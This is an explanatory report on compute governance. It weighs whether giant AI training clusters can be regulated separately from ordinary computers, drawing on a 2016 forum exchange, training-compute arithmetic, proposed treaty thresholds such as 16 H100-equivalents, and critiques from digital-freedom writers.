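# Are giant computers different in kind from ordinary computers for the purposes of regulation?

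## The question and what would count as an answer

Compute governance is the branch of AI policy that covers who may own or build the computers used to train AI systems, and what their owners must report ("compute" means computing power). Hardware attracts regulators because it is harder to copy, move and hide than software. A data centre with a hundred thousand processors is a very large building that uses as much electricity as a town. The European Union and California have already attached legal duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Some writers on AI risk want far stricter measures, up to an international body that would license or forbid the biggest machines.

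Most of these proposals depend on a line between giant computers and ordinary ones. Here, a giant computer is a machine or cluster large enough to train one of the most capable AI models of its time. An ordinary computer is a phone, laptop, games console or desktop that a household might own. Supporters of the line often compare it to the one between nuclear bombs and other bombs, since a state can keep nuclear weapons to itself and still let quarry owners use dynamite. Opponents reply that computers differ only in size, so a power to control the large ones is already, or will soon become, a power to control them all. An intermediate position accepts that there is no natural line but holds that the law may draw one anyway, as it does when it sets a voting age.

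### The exchange of 2016

An early, short version of the dispute appeared in late 2016, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, posted a roundup of his essays, *My recent posts* (2016), on the forum LessWrong. One of the listed essays, *Handling destructive technology* (Christiano, 2016), discusses the complaint that solving "AI control", his name for the problem of getting AI systems to do what their operators want, merely delays the inevitable. According to the complaint, someone will eventually invent a technology so destructive that only worldwide coordination can keep people from using it. If humanity achieves that coordination in time, it can also keep anyone from building dangerous AI, and if it never does, well-behaved AI won't save it. Christiano accepted the point about coordination but still thought work on AI control was valuable.

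In a separate discussion, Christiano gave a crude model of why. Let P1 be the probability that the world learns to coordinate before it builds AI that would be catastrophic without a solution to the control problem, and P2 the probability that it learns to do so before the next destructive technology after that. If there is no such later technology, solving AI control is worth 1 − P1, because the solution matters exactly when coordination comes too late for AI. If there is one, the value falls to P2 − P1. If P1 is 0.2 and P2 is 0.6, for example, the value falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Christiano claimed that the loss is at most about half, because a world that got through the arrival of AI without coordinating would have at least an even chance of doing so before the next destructive technology. His correspondent thought that chance was "really high", and nothing in the model supports the figure.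 The model matters here because it explains why Christiano was thinking about a worldwide authority. He needed to know whether one was possible and what would have to be given up to get it.

A commenter under the roundup objected that preventing everyone on Earth from building a dangerous technology seemed to him basically impossible without AI doing "incredibly intrusive work" everywhere. Christiano answered with a thought experiment about a world like ours in which one agency has exclusive access to all technology from after 1950. He called this a "singleton-lite", after the term "singleton" for a single decision-making body with nobody above it, and compared it to a modern state's effective monopoly on violence. Nobody else could run an AI, because the agency would control all the powerful computers. Nobody else could build a powerful computer, because the agency would control semiconductor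 production, or set up a semiconductor plant, because it would also control advanced manufacturing and chemical synthesis. The agency would mostly have to guard factories and data centres. A secret parallel industry would need hundreds of people working together, and states already watch for criminal groups of that size, so Christiano thought the agency could leave individuals largely alone. He preferred this to letting everybody keep powerful computers and having somebody watch what they all do with them.

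The replies were hostile. One commenter called the idea a dystopian nightmare and said he would prefer destruction by AI. Christiano asked how it differed, in terms of liberty, from state control of nuclear weapons. Another participant agreed that roughly such an arrangement already exists for nuclear technology. He did not find it obvious that extending it to powerful computers would infringe basic liberties, since licensed companies and laboratories could still use the machines if they showed that they were not building AI. He also noted in parentheses that people in the thread might have different definitions of "powerful computers", a point that deserved more attention than it got.

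A commenter named Lumifer objected that nuclear controls had not stopped North Korea, and that a monopoly on post-1950 technology would cover far more than supercomputers. "Basically everything that involves a transistor" would be kept in a government building, and people would need a security clearance to touch it. Another commenter added modern transport, the internet, farm machinery and nearly all of medicine to the list.

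Christiano conceded on North Korea that controls had stopped most actors but not all. He said on the transistor that the dates were a metaphor and that nobody was going to take existing technology away. An authority formed in 1935 to control technology from after 1950 stood for one formed in our future to control still later technology, such as that from after 2040. This report's question comes from what he said next, "I don't see the qualitative distinction between 'any computer' and 'giant computers'". It seemed to him to be the same discussion, shifted 60 years forward.

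The answer was, "Is there a qualitative distinction between 'any bomb' and 'nuclear bombs'?" The only reply in the thread contained no argument. Its writer said they had objections but doubted that continuing in that medium was a good use of anyone's time.

### What follows from denying the difference

Christiano's remark can be read as a concession to his critics. If controlling giant computers today is the same kind of act as controlling every computer from 1950 on, then anyone who finds the 1950 rule monstrous must also find it monstrous to control giant computers today. But anyone who can tolerate a few licensed bodies running today's giant computers must also allow that the same rule, imposed in 1950, might have been no worse. Every computer was a giant computer in 1950, when only a handful of electronic computers existed, each filled a room, and no household owned one or expected to.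 The equivalence alone doesn't settle which way to reason. That takes a separate judgement about one of the two cases, and the two sides in the thread started from different cases.

They also had different harms in mind, which makes the thread harder to follow. One is coercion: searches, informers, and police looking inside people's homes. By this measure, early control of all computers and present control of giant ones are indeed alike, and both look fairly mild, because the authority has only a few conspicuous sites to watch. The other harm is the loss of everything people would have gone on to do with the technology. The two cases may be alike here too, but this similarity is much less favorable to control. We can list what a ban in 1950 would have prevented because we have had the seventy-odd years of computing since. A ban on giant computers now might prevent as much, though nobody can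 list what would be lost. How much it would prevent depends on whether machines like today's giant computers become household machines in a later decade, as those of 1950 did.

The question about bombs challenges the equivalence itself. It also reveals a tension in Christiano's position, though the critic did not spell this out. Christiano had defended his imaginary agency by comparing it with state control of nuclear weapons. People accept that control partly because it leaves other explosives, and almost everything else, alone. Nuclear bombs are physically different enough from dynamite that a rule about one need never become a rule about the other. To justify control of computers in the same way, Christiano needed a similar gap between giant and ordinary computers, but he had just said that he saw none. He could have dropped the comparison, argued that giant computers are different in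 kind, or argued that control of nuclear weapons is acceptable for some reason unrelated to a gap.

The critic has the same problem. If he thinks that nuclear bombs really are different and that this justifies special rules for them, he accepts that special rules for the top of a scale can be legitimate, and he has to explain why the largest computers do not qualify. So both sides have to explain what makes the largest members of a class a separate kind.

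### How large a giant computer is

Engineers measure a computer's arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. A phone performs about 10^12 (a trillion) FLOP/s, and a good graphics card for gaming about 10^14. The H100, a processor that the American company Nvidia designed for AI work in data centres, reaches about 10^15. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, joined by fast links so that they work as one computer, has a rated speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. AI companies began to assemble clusters of that size in 2024. These figures are round and depend on how precisely the machine stores each number. An H100, for example, runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

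Training compute is a different quantity, and discussions of regulation often go wrong by confusing it with speed. It is the total number of operations that go into training a model, an amount of work, as a journey's length is a different thing from the speed of the car. A standard rule of thumb estimates it:

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six comes from counting operations. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much, which makes four more. The rule leaves out some smaller costs, and for models that use only a part of their parameters on each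 token, N has to count only the parameters in use.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The rule therefore gives 6 × 1.75×10^11 × 3×10^11, or roughly 3×10^23 FLOP, for its training. Training a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 FLOP.

To get from work to time one divides by speed, with an allowance for waste. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another, and 40% of the rated speed is a fair figure for a large run. The cluster then performs 0.4 × 10^20 = 4×10^19 useful operations a second, and 10^26 divided by 4×10^19 is 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same sum for the smaller machines gives this:

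| Machine | Rated speed (FLOP/s) | Time for 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 10^12 | about 7.9 million years |
| Gaming card | 10^14 | about 79,000 years |
| One H100 | 10^15 | about 7,900 years |
| Cluster of 100,000 H100s | 10^20 | about 29 days |

The long times are only theoretical, because a gaming card on its own could not sensibly start the job. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes before training begins, and the card has a few dozen gigabytes of memory.

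The table alone doesn't settle the question, because the size of a difference is weak evidence, in either direction, about whether it is a difference in kind. The cluster's 29 days and the gaming card's 79,000 years differ by a factor of a million. That is only a large difference of degree until somebody shows that something else changes with it. A big oil tanker carries over ten million times as much as a jerrycan, but the oil is the same. Water at 99°C is almost as hot as water at 101°C, yet at ordinary pressure only the hotter water will drive a steam engine.

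Of the factor of a million in the table, ten comes from using a specialised chip instead of a gaming card, and the other 100,000 comes from the number of chips. People can buy or rent a continuous range of machines between one H100 and the giant cluster, from a server with eight such chips, at nearly 10^16 FLOP/s, to clusters of a thousand or more, at 10^18 and upward. These machines are made of the same parts, so any difference between the largest and the smallest must come from something else.

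### Four tests for a natural line

A boundary is natural if it exists in the things themselves, whether or not any law recognises it, and conventional if it exists because people have agreed on it. The participants in 2016 argued about a "qualitative distinction" without saying what would count as one. The four tests below are this report's own, and are based on what allows a rule to apply to one class of objects without affecting a neighbouring class. Readers may reasonably want to add others.

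The most obvious evidence of a difference in kind would be a jump in effects at some level of training compute. If every tenfold increase in compute improves what a model can do by about the same amount, no level is a better place for a regulatory line than any other. But if models below some level cannot do a dangerous thing at all and models slightly above it can, an experiment could find where the line belongs. Much depends on what one measures, because a steady gain in skill can still abruptly change what the skill makes possible.

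A line is also more believable where few machines lie near it. If all machines were either household devices or vast clusters, with little in between, a legislator could set the threshold almost anywhere in the gap without misclassifying anyone. If many machines lie near the line, halving or doubling the threshold brings a new set of universities and mid-sized companies under the rule or releases them from it. This test is independent of whether effects jump at the line. There can be a gap in sizes without a jump in effects, because nobody had a reason to build machines of the sizes in between.

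For a natural line to hold, things below it must also be unable to do together what a thing above it does. A million gaming cards have, on paper, the same total speed as the cluster of 100,000 H100s. If their owners could link them over home internet connections and train the same model, a rule about giant computers would bind only people who keep all their chips in one building. The authority would have to accept that gap or start tracking gaming cards. One of Christiano's critics in 2016 raised a more extreme possibility, in which one ordinary machine would be enough and nobody would need to combine any. He thought the analogy with nuclear weapons began to fail if anyone with an ordinary programmer's setup could create a powerful AI, without an industrial process that is hard to start from nothing.

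Last, the line between giant and ordinary computers has to stay in the right place as technology improves. Better hardware brings ordinary machines closer to a number that once described only giants. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability (this is called algorithmic efficiency), so the dangerous level falls towards what ordinary machines can do. For example, if better methods halved the compute needed every year, a limit fixed at 10^26 FLOP would after ten years be about a thousand times too high to stop the models it was written to stop. Christiano's talk of a discussion shifted by 60 years amounts to a claim that computers fail this test, though he never said that a giant computer and a laptop are alike today.

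The four tests do not bear equally on the critics' fear. If there is no jump in effects, or if many machines sit near the line, a regulator will find it harder to justify one number over another and will treat some owners unfairly, but the rule will still cover large installations and exempt laptops. Failing the test on combination or the one on staying put is worse, because either failure could force a regulator who wants to keep the rule effective to extend it from data centres to office servers and eventually to home computers. The end point would be roughly Lumifer's locked building full of transistors, so supporters of control who want to avoid it need good answers on those two tests above all.

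## The view that giant computers are a separate kind of thing

People who see giant computers as a separate kind of thing usually point to more than size. They argue that a government can regulate a giant computer in ways it can't regulate a laptop or a piece of software. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) gave this argument what has become its standard form.

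Anyone building an AI model needs data, algorithms and compute. In an early report on AI chips (processors like the H100), Khan (2020) argued that general-purpose software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets for export controls, so governments turn to the hardware.

Sastry and colleagues named four properties that make hardware a better target. Large-scale AI computing is detectable, because training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes thousands of chips, which need a building, cooling and a great deal of power. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer as of March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts its hardware cost at about $7 billion and its power draw at about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. AI computing is also excludable, meaning somebody can keep a particular user away from it, because a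 chip is an object that can only be in one place. It is quantifiable, because an inspector who counts the chips in a building and knows their rated speed can work out the most training the building could have done in a month. Its supply chain is concentrated, because only a few companies can make the chips or the machines that make them.

Sastry and colleagues warned that badly aimed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power, and they advised regulators to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from the rules.

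The advice is needed because the four properties alone don't distinguish giant computers from ordinary ones. Only detectability depends on size. A customs officer can stop a laptop as easily as a rack of servers, a clerk can count laptops, and the factories that make the most advanced phone processors are among the few that can make AI chips. So the paper makes a good case that a government could regulate AI computing, but a weaker one that the biggest machines are a separate kind of thing. To exempt laptops, a regulator has to define what counts as large or as an AI chip.

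### Plan A and the comparison with controlled medicines

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scheme of this sort, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control the pace of AI to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, each government expects the other to cheat if it can, so the agreement works only if both know where the chips are.

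Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text but declined to be a co-author, describes the chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, the companies that buy the chips, and the data centres that house them would all have to register with the government and submit to inspections. Buyers would need further permission to resell chips, and data centres would pass inspection only if they were very secure against cyberattack. The chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that let either government halt their work at any time. Until that software exists, cruder kill switches would do. Data centres that train AI models would also have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and there would have to be a way to prove that they run the code they claim to run.

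Chips that have already left the factory are harder to deal with than new ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander says that most of them sit in data centres too big to hide, and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. The plan estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of all chips and move them to licensed sites that the other side may inspect. If the world held ten million H100-equivalents (the computing power of ten million Nvidia H100s), the missing 1.5% would come to 150,000, more than the giant cluster described earlier. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan aims to finish within a decade or two.

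Alexander says nobody would need a licence for a laptop, because AI chips are very different from consumer hardware. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device doesn't contain one. He also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on household devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. He concedes that the plan would tax or redesign consumer chips if their production seemed likely to roughly double, and that it would ban training new open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run.

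The price test works, but it identifies a kind of chip and is a poor guide to the size of a machine. A single H100 in a university laboratory counts as special under this test, even though it is small by any other measure. The test also depends on one year's prices.

Alexander's main comparison is with controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. In the United States, the factories that make these drugs register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies do much the same, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database open to every doctor in the state. Alexander complains of extra forms, arguments with pharmacists and occasional crippling shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and he doesn't think the rules have turned life into a "global panopticon". He thinks chipmakers should be easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them and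 bigger companies own them.

From this he concludes that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for how annoying their regulation is, and would raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. He makes clear in a footnote that these are guesses. He estimated a move from the 40th percentile to the 75th, a chip expert told him 20th to 95th, and Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, gave 60th to 97th. Their estimates of the industry's current percentile differ by as much as 40 points.

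The comparison is sounder than the percentiles, but it needs a condition that Alexander leaves out. In the same essay he blames the ban on cocaine for no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug cartels. American law controls cocaine and Xanax under the same statute, so registration and inspection can't explain why one outcome is mild and the other violent. A likelier explanation is that most people with a medical reason to take Xanax can get it lawfully, while the demand for cocaine goes almost entirely to illegal producers, who can make it in a jungle. Nobody can make an H100 that way, so the comparison supports Alexander on secret factories. It is less reassuring on smuggling, because Plan A would put a ceiling on the compute that any company may use, and companies that wanted more would have good reason to pay smugglers. Even so, those smugglers would be supplying data centres, so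 the police would have little cause to search bedrooms.

The halt switch has no counterpart in medicine, since no foreign government can close an American pharmacy. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for offering no procedure for the two countries to settle a dispute before one shuts down the other's most valuable investments and the other retaliates. It asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". This is a serious objection to the agreement, but not to the line between giant and ordinary computers, because the parties at risk are governments and the owners of data centres. If anything, a switch that two rival states would fight over makes the largest sites look more like missile silos than pharmacies.

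### How low the line can go

Those who fear AI most propose the lowest threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the thinking at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book, argues that superhuman AI built by anything like present methods would cause human extinction. They suggested international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of processor that includes both gaming cards and the H100.

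MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) later proposed, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same limit. According to a footnote to its Article II, 16 is twice the number the book called clearly safe, but is "likely still safe for some time yet".

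Scher and colleagues propose a second pair of limits, on training compute. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. GPT-3, at about 3×10^23 FLOP, would have needed approval, and a model trained with more than about 3.3 times as much compute would be illegal. The 10^26 FLOP run that occupies a giant cluster for a month is 100 times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

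The treaty sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents and compares other chips with the H100 using a score called Total Processing Performance. The score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 990 × 16 = 15,840. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, and 1,980 × 8 is also 15,840, so an owner can't change the score by changing the precision. The limit is 16 times this, or 253,440. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if somebody has networked them to do a job together.

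An earlier draft, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, tried to do without such a number by defining "advanced hardware" as powerful chips that can be used to build AI systems above a "Danger Threshold". This ties the rule to the danger, but an inspector could not apply it by measuring a chip, because what can be built depends on how many chips the owner has and how long they run. A commenter on *International Treaty for Global Compute Caps* pointed out that the draft also left "large concentrations" undefined.

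The notes to *Article V* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies give several reasons for setting the limit at 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years, so an unmonitored owner could do small training runs but would find a prohibited one impractical. Very few individuals own that much hardware, and a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit. The drafters also considered a lower limit but decided against it, partly because small clusters are hard to find. The following table extends their two training times to larger clusters and adds their judgement of how easily an authority could find each size. The times assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which makes them about two and a half times shorter than those in the earlier table.

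| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | difficult |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | starts to become difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | easy |

A threshold meant to cover frontier training in the mid-2020s would belong somewhere near 10,000 chips. A cluster of that size takes a few months to complete a 10^26 FLOP run, and an intelligence service could probably find the building. Such a cluster has all four of the properties Sastry and colleagues describe. A 16-chip cluster mostly lacks one of them, detectability, so inspectors would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting and whistleblowers.

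A line at 16 H100s separates household computers from institutional ones, but it does a poor job of separating giant computers from smaller institutional ones. The limit is about 160 times the speed of a good gaming card, and reaching it costs $500,000, so a household is unlikely to cross it by accident. But most of the machines just above the line are giant only compared with home computers. The drafters' own examples of what the rule would cover include three eight-chip servers in the same building, which is 24 H100s. A university department might own such a cluster. It has about one four-thousandth of the speed of the giant one and would need more than a century for a 10^26 FLOP run.

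MIRI's researchers would answer that they never meant the limit to cover only today's giant computers. They argue that nobody can predict at what level of training AI becomes dangerous, so the limit should be well below any level that might be dangerous. That is a reasonable argument for a low limit if one shares their estimate of the danger, but it rests on caution and would justify a limit of 8 or 100 about as well. The drafters expect that the authority running the treaty might have to cut the limit to 8.

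Supporters of this view also doubt that a limit on hardware would last by itself. Scher and colleagues write that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if research into better training methods continued, so they want to restrict that research too. *Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies covers research into decentralised training (training one model on machines in different places) and into training methods for consumer hardware. Supporters who want a research ban for this reason accept that the difference between giant and ordinary computers is not enough to maintain the line between them.

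The definition of an AI chip is also a weak point. *Article II* covers chips designed mainly for AI, but it adds that the term may include hardware built for other purposes if it can be effectively repurposed, and it leaves the details to an annex that nobody has written. A top gaming card could well qualify. One card would fall far below the limit and its owner would notice nothing, but a hall with 200 of them would be a covered cluster. Governments would also be expected to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, though not to register every chip. As home hardware gets faster, that provision will reach individual buyers long before the limit of 16 does.

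### Whether anyone can withhold the chips

Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI has nothing like enriched uranium. A state cannot build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, however many physicists it employs, and few people outside the nuclear industry have any use for either. AI developers use published methods, text from the internet, and chips mass-produced for commercial customers. There seems to be no single ingredient that a government could restrict.

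Supporters reply that the chips are the ingredient. In one respect they are harder to come by than enriched uranium, since North Korea and Pakistan have enriched uranium but neither can make anything like an H100. Alexander names Nvidia and Huawei as examples of the few companies that can design AI chips. Firms such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China own the factories that can produce them. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

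The chip shortage strengthens the reply. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) reported in May 2026 that AI companies wanted to expand faster than their suppliers allowed, and that chip production was replacing electricity as the tightest limit on new computing power. While the shortage lasts, a company refused chips by one supplier can't easily get them from another. Chips also wear out or become outdated quickly. The notes to Article VI of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* put their working life at typically a few years. For this reason, sales of chips to countries inside the treaty would normally be approved, but there would be no such presumption for the machines that make them. A country that leaves the treaty must soon buy more chips unless it has bought a factory to make its own.

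American export controls show that a government can withhold chips, and also that it can easily reverse that decision. For some time the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy was the H20, a model cut down for the Chinese market. By early 2026 the American government had moved to allow sales of the H200, though delivery dates were still uncertain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20 and well suited to large-scale training. Alexander reports that the new policy came with strict conditions, requiring chipmakers to know their customers and their customers' customers, certify physical security, and send the chips to an outside laboratory for testing. The government could impose these conditions because Chinese firms still wanted the American product. But its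 decision to sell was a commercial and political choice that governments have rarely made about weapons-grade uranium.

China also has Huawei's chips, which the Institute for Security and Technology rates behind the H200 in software and in the networking of large clusters. Because of this second, inferior supply chain, the United States can delay a Chinese giant computer and make it more expensive but probably can't prevent it. Preventing it would require both governments to cooperate, as Plan A and MIRI's agreement each assume. The concentration of chipmaking is a much better answer to the critics when the target is a smaller state, a company or a terrorist group, because none of these could build a rival industry soon enough to matter.

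However, concentration cannot show that giant computers are separate from ordinary ones. Epoch AI points out that the companies that supply memory for AI chips also supply it for smartphones, cars and games consoles, and that when part of the supply chain falls behind, the effects spread well beyond AI. A rule on finished AI chips can avoid affecting phones, but a rule on memory factories or lithography machines, where control would be tightest, would also affect the supply of ordinary computers unless officials decided which finished products went into data centres.

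## The view that there is no line and control would reach every computer

Some opponents think that no rule could stay confined to finished AI chips either. Christiano only stated in 2016 that he saw no qualitative difference between giant computers and others, but campaigners for software freedom had by then worked out an argument. It starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. A program that trains a dangerous AI could therefore run on a laptop as well as in a data centre. To stop anyone from running it, a government would have to control every computer, by watching what people do with their computers or by putting a monitor inside each one.

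In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that could do any calculation that any other machine of its type could do, given the right instructions. Programmers call a device with this property universal, or Turing-complete. A phone is universal, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s can't compute anything that the phone couldn't also compute with unlimited memory and time. Nobody disputes this, and if nothing else about computers mattered, there would be no natural line between giant computers and ordinary ones.

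### A computer that refuses one program

Cory Doctorow, a novelist who campaigns for digital rights, gave an early version of the argument in *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), a talk to a hackers' congress about the general-purpose computer. He used copyright as his first example.

According to Doctorow, legislators judge a proposal by whether it will work and what else it will affect. Nobody would try to stop bank robberies by regulating wheels, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. A ban on hands-free phones in cars is more reasonable, since a car without one is still a car. Doctorow argued that a computer is more like the wheel, though legislators tend to think of a program as a feature, like the phone. Engineers don't know how to build a computer that runs every program except a forbidden one. They can only build an ordinary computer with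 extra software that watches for the forbidden program and stops it against the owner's wishes, which he called "a computer with spyware".

Doctorow's main evidence came from the entertainment industry. Sony put hidden software on 6 million audio CDs. The software blocked users from reading the sound files and made the computer's operating system conceal that it was running. Companies also kept needing new rules to protect the old ones. A company that locked a file had to stop users from saving an unlocked copy, then from finding the key, then from telling each other where the key was. Doctorow expected industries with better reasons than the record companies to make similar demands. He admitted that some programs would frighten him too. American regulators had already asked whether to require locked-down computers in software-controlled radios, since new software could make a baby monitor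 interfere with air traffic control.

This argument concerns rules about programs, whereas MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a rule about quantity. Computers below the limit would not have to refuse to run anything. The argument applies more directly to the data centres in Plan A, where the halt switch and the proof that a site is running the code it claims to run would both let outsiders overrule a computer's owner. Most people would probably accept that in a Google data centre but object to it on their computer at home.

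Controls on data centres could reach people at home, because much of the work people do on a laptop happens in a data centre. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this objection to Plan A, which would let governments read the traffic of AI data centres through taps on optical cables. Plan A also predicts that almost the whole economy will depend on AI. It does propose that some companies keep no record of what consumers type, but according to the essay, it caps this fully private use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide while allowing up to 100 billion for use without that protection.

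One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. The objection is still serious, and it would hold even if laptops couldn't train anything, because it applies to reading what users send to a data centre. A government could count chips and record the size of training runs without reading what users send, provided it could reliably tell training from ordinary use.

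### Togelius and the laptop

Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, applied the argument to AI in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023). He doesn't believe that AI threatens human survival, but he asked what regulation would involve if it did. He concluded that "any kind of effective AI regulation would need to regulate personal computing".

He thinks nuclear controls work because a bomb requires uranium, specialised centrifuges, billions of dollars and thousands of people. Today's best AI systems instead rely on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. This is mostly a matter of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and any computer can do it.

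Togelius also argues that nobody knows which methods AI developers will use next. A proposed limit on the number of parameters in a model, for example, might miss a future system that consists of many small models that communicate, or that keeps most of its knowledge in ordinary text and spreadsheets. If the law restricted one method, researchers would find another that did the same job, as they have often done before. They can already write planning programs with tree search, constraint satisfaction or evolutionary algorithms. A regulator would therefore need an "ever-evolving definition" of advanced AI and the power to look for it on people's phones. Togelius would prefer a ban on regulating large models, with rules only for products such as credit scoring or cancer diagnosis.

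This is a good objection to limits on parameters, but a much weaker one to limits on training compute. A law could count operations the same way whatever the method, and could add up those used to train a hundred small models. For Togelius's objection to work against compute limits, some future method would have to need so much less computation that people could build a dangerous system on home computers. His examples show researchers getting similar results in different ways, but none shows a saving that large.

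### From "can run" to "can run in useful time"

Two computers can both be universal and still run at very different speeds. A reader of Astral Codex Ten gave the example of a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a credit card. It can do any calculation that his gaming desktop can, given enough time and storage, but he thought that calling it "not quite as efficient" understated the difference.

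Togelius observes that a typical desktop has more storage than the largest AI models take up. That may be true, but using a model is much harder than storing it. A home drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second needs almost five minutes to read the 2,000 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model. If the model uses all its parameters on every token, the drive has to read them again each time, so an answer of 100 tokens would take about eight hours. Training a model is far more demanding than using it.

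The missing premise is easier to see if we write out the time that training would take:

T = C / (u × n × S)

Here C is the training compute needed for a dangerous model, S is the rated speed of one ordinary machine, n is the number of such machines that somebody can make work together, and u is the fraction of their rated speed that they achieve. Universality guarantees only that T is finite, provided there is enough memory. To reach the conclusion that control must extend to every computer, an opponent has to add something like this:

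*While the rule is still needed, better methods or faster hardware will let a person or small group make a dangerous AI on ordinary machines, in a time and at a cost they would accept.*

With the earlier figures, a good gaming card would need about 79,000 years for 10^26 FLOP. The ratio of C to S would have to halve a little over 16 times to reduce that to one year, which would take about 16 years at one halving a year and about 33 at one every two years. With 100 cards working together without extra losses, only about ten halvings would be needed. Later sections cover the actual rates and the difficulty of making the cards work together. With the premise added, the argument is a forecast about this ratio, and it does not rule out a regulator exempting laptops today and for some years to come.

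Supporters of control largely accept that the forecast might come true. MIRI's researchers want to restrict research into better training methods for this reason, and Plan A provides for taxing or redesigning consumer chips.

Some of Alexander's readers doubted that cheap training at home would matter by then. One imagined a laptop that, in ten years, could train a model like Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public as potentially dangerous. He argued that by then the leading laboratories' models would have secured the world's computers against attack and would be able to make vaccines within days, so a home-made Mythos would be a "fun toy". He added that home hardware would become a problem only if progress in the leading models levelled off. This is a problem for Plan A, whose purpose is to hold back that progress. The longer a treaty keeps the largest models where they are, the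 more time ordinary machines have to catch up.

Another reader would accept controls only on hardware too powerful to run at home from a normal 120-volt outlet, and only if the rule would never cover home machines, however far technology advanced. This exemption would permanently settle the fear about home computers. But if the premise about cost is true, it would eventually cover dangerous machines too, and the government would have to choose between keeping the exemption and achieving the rule's purpose.

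### The many uses of a chip

Another argument for this conclusion is that AI chips have far more direct uses than uranium. The blogger thedavidsj writes in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity. Electricity has countless uses, but the uranium stays in the power station, so inspectors can monitor the station without monitoring everyone who uses its electricity. AI chips themselves have countless uses, so to find out whether someone is using one dangerously, an inspector has to look at what that person is doing with it.

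The blogger thedavidsj claims expertise in the computing used to train and run models, and a leading role in advising the American government on chip export controls. After spending months looking for a technical way to pick out only the excessively risky computations while protecting other users' privacy, thedavidsj concluded that probably none exists. This is only one specialist's report, but the specialist was hoping to succeed. The blogger also warns that whoever ran a strict worldwide regime would hold great power and might use it to make an authoritarian government permanent, but accepts some export controls and some identity checks on customers. This position is more moderate than Togelius's, since it treats the danger as growing with the severity of the controls.

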